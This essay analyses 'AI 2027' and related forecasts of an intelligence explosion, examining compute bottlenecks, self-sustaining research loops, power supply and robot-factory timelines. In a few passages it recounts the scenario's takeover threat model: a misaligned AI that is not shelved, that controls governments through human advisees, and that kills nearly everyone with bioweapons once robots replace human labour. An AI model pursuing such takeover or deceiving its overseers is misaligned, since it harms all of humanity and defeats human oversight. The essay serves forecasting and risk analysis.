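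People disagree about what Vice President JD Vance took from AI 2027. Those who hoped it would make politicians more careful could point out that he had read a long warning about losing control of AI and had not ruled out a pause. Others noticed that he doubted a pause because China might not stop too, and that OpenBrain's executives make a similar argument when the safety team asks them to shelve Agent-4. In the race ending, the oversight committee accepts that argument and nearly everyone dies.

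The text can be read both ways. In the slowdown ending, safety also depends on staying ahead of China, and the President closes five companies' projects to protect the lead. A reader could reasonably conclude that America must win the race before it can be cautious. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they recommend neither ending, and in "AI 2040", which they published a year after the interview, the American and Chinese governments slow down together. But Vance had read only the earlier scenario, in which the most prominent argument about China is against stopping.

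In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI is voters' top concern in the spring of 2028, and most of them want it to stop. The fictional Vice President runs for president on the administration's record of keeping OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence, and says little about how the administration pushed AI forward.

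## Limits set by chips, power, experiments and factories

Critics of fast takeoffs often merge two claims about physical limits. The first is that progress inside the lab would stall because even an AI that does the work of a million researchers needs chips to test its ideas. The second is that, outside the lab, even a superhuman AI would need years to build factories, run trials and connect power stations. Either claim could be true without the other. A lab might reach superintelligence in 2028 and then wait a decade for useful robots, or research might stall for lack of chips while ordinary AI spread through industry.

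Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a takeoff that lasts decades if both claims hold. In that scenario, AIs get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and use the new chips to get a little smarter still.

### Replacing chips with researchers

Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a lab's research effort *F* depends on its computing power for experiments, *K*, and its research labour, *L*, whether human or AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula, in which σ stays constant:

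*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes, like cooks and ovens. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Take γ = ½ and start with *K* = *L* = 1, so that *F* = 1. Now multiply labour by 100 and leave the chips alone. With σ = ½, both exponents inside the bracket are −1, and

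*F* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98.

A hundred times the researchers barely doubles the effort, and infinitely many would only double it. With σ = 2, the exponents inside the bracket are ½, and

*F* = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = ½ (poor substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (good substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

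When inputs are poor substitutes, the ceiling on research effort depends on γ, the weight of computing power. At σ = ½ the ceiling is 1/γ, so if the weight were a tenth, research effort could grow tenfold. Poor substitution rules out a runaway process but can still allow a large one-time gain.

According to Whitfill and Wu, if chips and labour are poor substitutes, algorithms can improve explosively only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI. If chips and labour are good substitutes, an explosion only requires the extra AI labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they think is possible.

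### What ten years of lab spending can reveal

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek gave each researcher between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the more computing power the labs gave each researcher in response, the higher σ must be. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers good substitutes.

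But the best models also grew enormously. If a lab learns only from experiments nearly as large as the best model, it should count how many of those it can afford, and the price of each rose faster than wages. Counting this way, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

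The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Their series for research computing is therefore the training series divided by three. The training series is also an explanatory variable in the second version, which partly explains why that version fits the data almost perfectly. The first version is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu priced computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between good and poor substitutes.

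Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has long argued that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. He co-wrote a paper with Chan and colleagues, who call the evidence on computing power mixed. They answer the objection by saying that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and more research could improve the extrapolation.

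Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this reply. If a lab can learn what it needs from a run a thousandth of the full size, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run. They assume that this ratio stays constant and that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small runs. Davidson and those who share his view expect AI to be better at it, but nobody has yet measured whether it is.

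Some evidence suggests that better algorithms may not make up for a limited supply of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better algorithms make the first stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If improvements pay off mainly in large models, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have better algorithms than it could use. But they also suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suited plentiful chips because the supply was growing, and might find other methods if it stopped.

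Davidson has also studied a wider loop with several economists, in which AI improves both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, he found that automating both quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. But that loop depends on chip factories, so it can't go faster than people or machines can build them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, doesn't model shortages of chips for training or experiments.

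### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, ask whether an acceleration in AI progress would be self-sustaining, a question that doesn't depend on knowing σ. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. For that to happen, a better model has to raise research productivity enough for the next improvement to come faster than the last.

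They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, so they assume that 1% more research effort yields algorithms 1% better. Multiplying a model's effective computing power by ten adds about 15 points to the index, or 6.5 points for each factor of *e* (about 2.7). If *x* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point, the loop sustains itself when

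1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, which means *x* > 0.15.

So each point has to make research about 15% more productive. To roughly estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave Anthropic's engineers almost no help at the start of that period, and the engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4/16, or about 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value lower. They think the value is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

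The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research in which 1% more effort yields a gain of 1.2% to 1.9%. At 1.9%, the threshold drops to about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough. To meet the 15% threshold, staff would have to report a gain of about twelvefold over the same 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported almost that much in the informal October 2026 polls, but they were probably using a model with a higher score, which increases the gain they would need to report.

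Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways an acceleration could fade after a strong start. Training a model might require two processes whose costs add up, only one of which AI can improve. As that process gets cheaper, the other makes up more of the total cost, and the savings level off. A process may also be close to its natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

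This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with no clear bottleneck in the year ahead. Progress can speed up a lot while the supply of chips grows and still not sustain itself if that growth stops.

### How "AI 2027" handles the shortage of computing power

"AI 2027" does account for scarce chips. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human. Together they do the work of 15 million people, yet algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50 times because, as Kokotajlo and colleagues write, the company is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments".

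Early in the story OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees. If all of them do research, Agent-4 multiplies the company's labour by 5,000. The formula above turns that into a speed-up of 2 if σ is ½, about 71 if σ is 1, and about 1,300 if σ is 2. The story's discount is therefore close to the one for σ = 1. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for the shortage, but not for the possibility that researchers are nearly useless without more experiments.

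The speed-up also passes 50. Agent-4 reaches 70 in the slowdown ending, and its successor Safer-3 reaches 200 by February 2028. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives speed-ups of 250 for an AI vastly better than any human at AI research and 2,000 for superintelligence, all without any increase in training compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six AI safety researchers on Slack to estimate how much having fewer chips slows research. The median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power, they would work at 60% of their current speed. Researchers at the leading labs depend more on chips, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, and guessed that with a thirtieth of the chips research would run at 22% speed. Staff who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the chips for each hour of thought, so they get 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as much done. Adjusting for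 extra copies of the AI, for making every copy as good as the best researcher, and for the lack of variety among copies brings the total to 26.

They checked this against a survey in which five current or former lab employees imagined having 30 fast AI copies of each colleague. After similar adjustments the answer was 24, and they settled on 25. A third method, multiplying many separate gains together, gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

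Lab experience entered this part of the "AI 2027" forecast at second hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were average. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of about 4, and the median was 6.25. The friends knew their colleagues and had seen experiments succeed and fail, so they were better placed to answer than an outsider. But they were relying on impressions, which METR has found to be unreliable for questions about productivity. And someone who says they could manage with a tenth of the chips is describing their own project, which doesn't show whether small experiments give the right answer for the largest models.

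The speed-ups above 25-fold depend on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI could be at least a thousand times better at this than the best humans, because they see no sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range and no reason to believe people are near the limit. Both could be true even if the largest possible improvement were far less than a thousandfold.

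Training time limits progress separately from chips. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and a lab that has to finish one model before starting the next can train only about four a year, no matter how skilled its staff are. Labs can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient. In AI 2027, Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train.

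### Aschenbrenner's forecasts of power and chips

"Situational Awareness" gives these limits even more weight. Aschenbrenner predicts a speed-up of only about tenfold, mainly because he expects automated AI researchers to have too few chips for experiments. He devotes a chapter to building more, and thinks supplying the electric power will be the hardest part.

He expected the largest computing cluster to draw about 1 gigawatt around 2026, 10 gigawatts around 2028 and 100 gigawatts around 2030, when it would cost more than a trillion dollars. A cluster drawing 100 gigawatts all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what American power stations generated in 2024. His projection has the largest cluster's power draw growing about 3.2 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3 times a year, so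 the total, at least, has grown about as fast as he expected the largest cluster's power draw to grow.

Spending has also kept up with forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that annual spending on data centres would double to $400 billion over 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about that much on capital projects that year, though not all of it was for AI. OpenAI and its partners began building a site in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, close to the capacity Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026.

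Electricity generation is further behind his forecast that it would grow by tens of percent. Growth of 20% between 2024 and 2030 requires an average of about 3% a year, and 30% requires about 4.5%. Generation grew by between 2% and 3% in 2025, which was fast after nearly two decades of hardly any growth but too slow to meet his forecast.

Aschenbrenner proposed closing the gap with natural gas. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, and that the rigs already working in one Appalachian gas field could drill them in under a year. But a power station also needs turbines, and by the end of 2025 the main manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold most of their production for the next several years. A company that orders one in 2026 may not get it before the date Aschenbrenner gave for superintelligence.

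Other shortages appeared where he had expected them. He had named memory, and the packaging that joins it to processors, as bottlenecks in chip production, and in autumn 2025 the memory maker SK Hynix announced that it had already sold its output for 2026. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's main problem was now finding enough power and finished buildings for its chips, rather than getting the chips themselves.

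Local opposition, which Aschenbrenner largely left out, has so far been a smaller obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, less than the price of the single cluster Aschenbrenner expects in 2028. But the larger steps in his forecast are still to come, and a power shortage that a 1-gigawatt site can get around by renting turbines may stop a 100-gigawatt site altogether.

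### Robots and factories after superintelligence

Most of the physical change in "AI 2027" comes after the software explosion. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins converting factories in February 2028, and output is forecast to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, output reaches the same level by the end of the year. "AI 2027" acknowledges that "the bottleneck is physical", since somebody has to buy, assemble and move all the equipment.

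If a humanoid robot weighs 70 kilograms, a million of them weigh about as much as 40,000 cars, so the number is not so implausible by weight. But robots need motors, gears and sensors that car factories don't make, and every supplier of those parts would have to expand at the same time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that their conversion is faster than any in history. They attribute the speed to superintelligences, which would tell each worker by phone which piece to install and track every supplier's deliveries. They mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt". The example only partly supports their case. Clever management did save time, but Musk's company also saved time by using an empty appliance factory in Memphis and running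 existing portable gas turbines while it waited for the grid.

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare converting factories to robot production with American industry in the Second World War, when carmakers switched to building bombers. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. They estimate that a self-sufficient robot economy would also double in about a year, and faster while it can buy from the human economy. But Ford needed about three years from breaking ground at its Willow Run plant to producing a bomber an hour. Wartime factories also grew by taking workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which can't go on indefinitely.

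The limit on growth matters more later in the race ending of AI 2027, in which robots have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. At one doubling a year, the robot economy would then be only a little more than twice as large as at the end of 2028. It would have to double many times faster to cover that much ocean, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the boost from trading with humans shrinks as the robot economy grows. Better machine designs could make up for this, but the necessary growth rate has no industrial precedent.

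### Critics of the physical timetable

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, told Patel in April 2025 that they expected AGI to take about three more decades. They compared calling the coming change an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower mattered, but so did the new kinds of finance, transport and farming that had to develop alongside it. They think AI will likewise need the whole economy to grow around it, so research automation alone is a poor guide to the speed of change.

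The model by Cunningham and colleagues gives this view some support. They separate abilities that help an AI improve algorithms from abilities that are useful in the wider economy, and show that the first kind can accelerate without the second. A lab might make enormous progress in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but much less in work that needs slow feedback from the world. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but concede that superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

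In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, instead accepted the story's physical build-up for the sake of argument and asked what else would follow. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest should by then be able to fit buildings with air filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps. That would make it much harder to kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, as Consensus-1 does in the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that by then every powerful AI in their story is on the same side. Even so, Buterin is right that the machines in the story build very fast while human defences hardly change.

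The race ending would still be dangerous if factories were slow, because an AI that controls governments and armies can do a great deal of harm without robots, through people who follow its advice. It needs robots to keep its data centres running after the people are gone. If robots took fifteen years instead of two, the AI would depend on humans for much longer, and humans would have more time to notice what it was doing.

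### Whether lab work hides the physical world

Lab work happens almost entirely on computers, so a forecaster who learned about AI there might underestimate the limits set by physical construction. Lab researchers compete for chips, which should teach them that the need to run experiments limits progress, but their job wouldn't teach them how long it takes to qualify a supplier of robot gearboxes. On this theory, insiders should forecast computing power well and factories poorly, which is roughly the pattern in "AI 2027".

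The pattern may have a simpler explanation, though. Kokotajlo and his colleagues list no manufacturing experience in their published biographies, and a team without it would probably have found factories difficult to write about even if Kokotajlo had never joined OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner is a counterexample to the theory, because he wrote at length about gas wells although his job at OpenAI had no more to do with power stations than Kokotajlo's did. He covers factories in much less detail. He expects AI to direct human workers at first and robots soon afterwards, but he doesn't give a timetable as detailed as his one for electricity.

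Other lab veterans do expect the physical world to slow progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist, argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He expected about a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one, partly because cells and animals take time to respond. Andrej Karpathy, who expected AGI to take about a decade, had spent five years running Tesla's self-driving software and often refers to how long the last few failures took to remove. Both men had worked on problems where real-world results come slowly, so experience before or between lab jobs may matter more than the lab job. Two people can't establish that, and Erdil and Besiroglu reached an even slower forecast without either kind of experience.

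Experience running factories doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that several companies, such as Tesla, will have built large fleets of robots by 2027, and the superintelligence in their story relies on the factories and data behind those fleets. Musk, who has built more car factories than any other head of an AI lab, aimed to produce about 5,000 of Tesla's Optimus robots in 2025, but the company fell far short.
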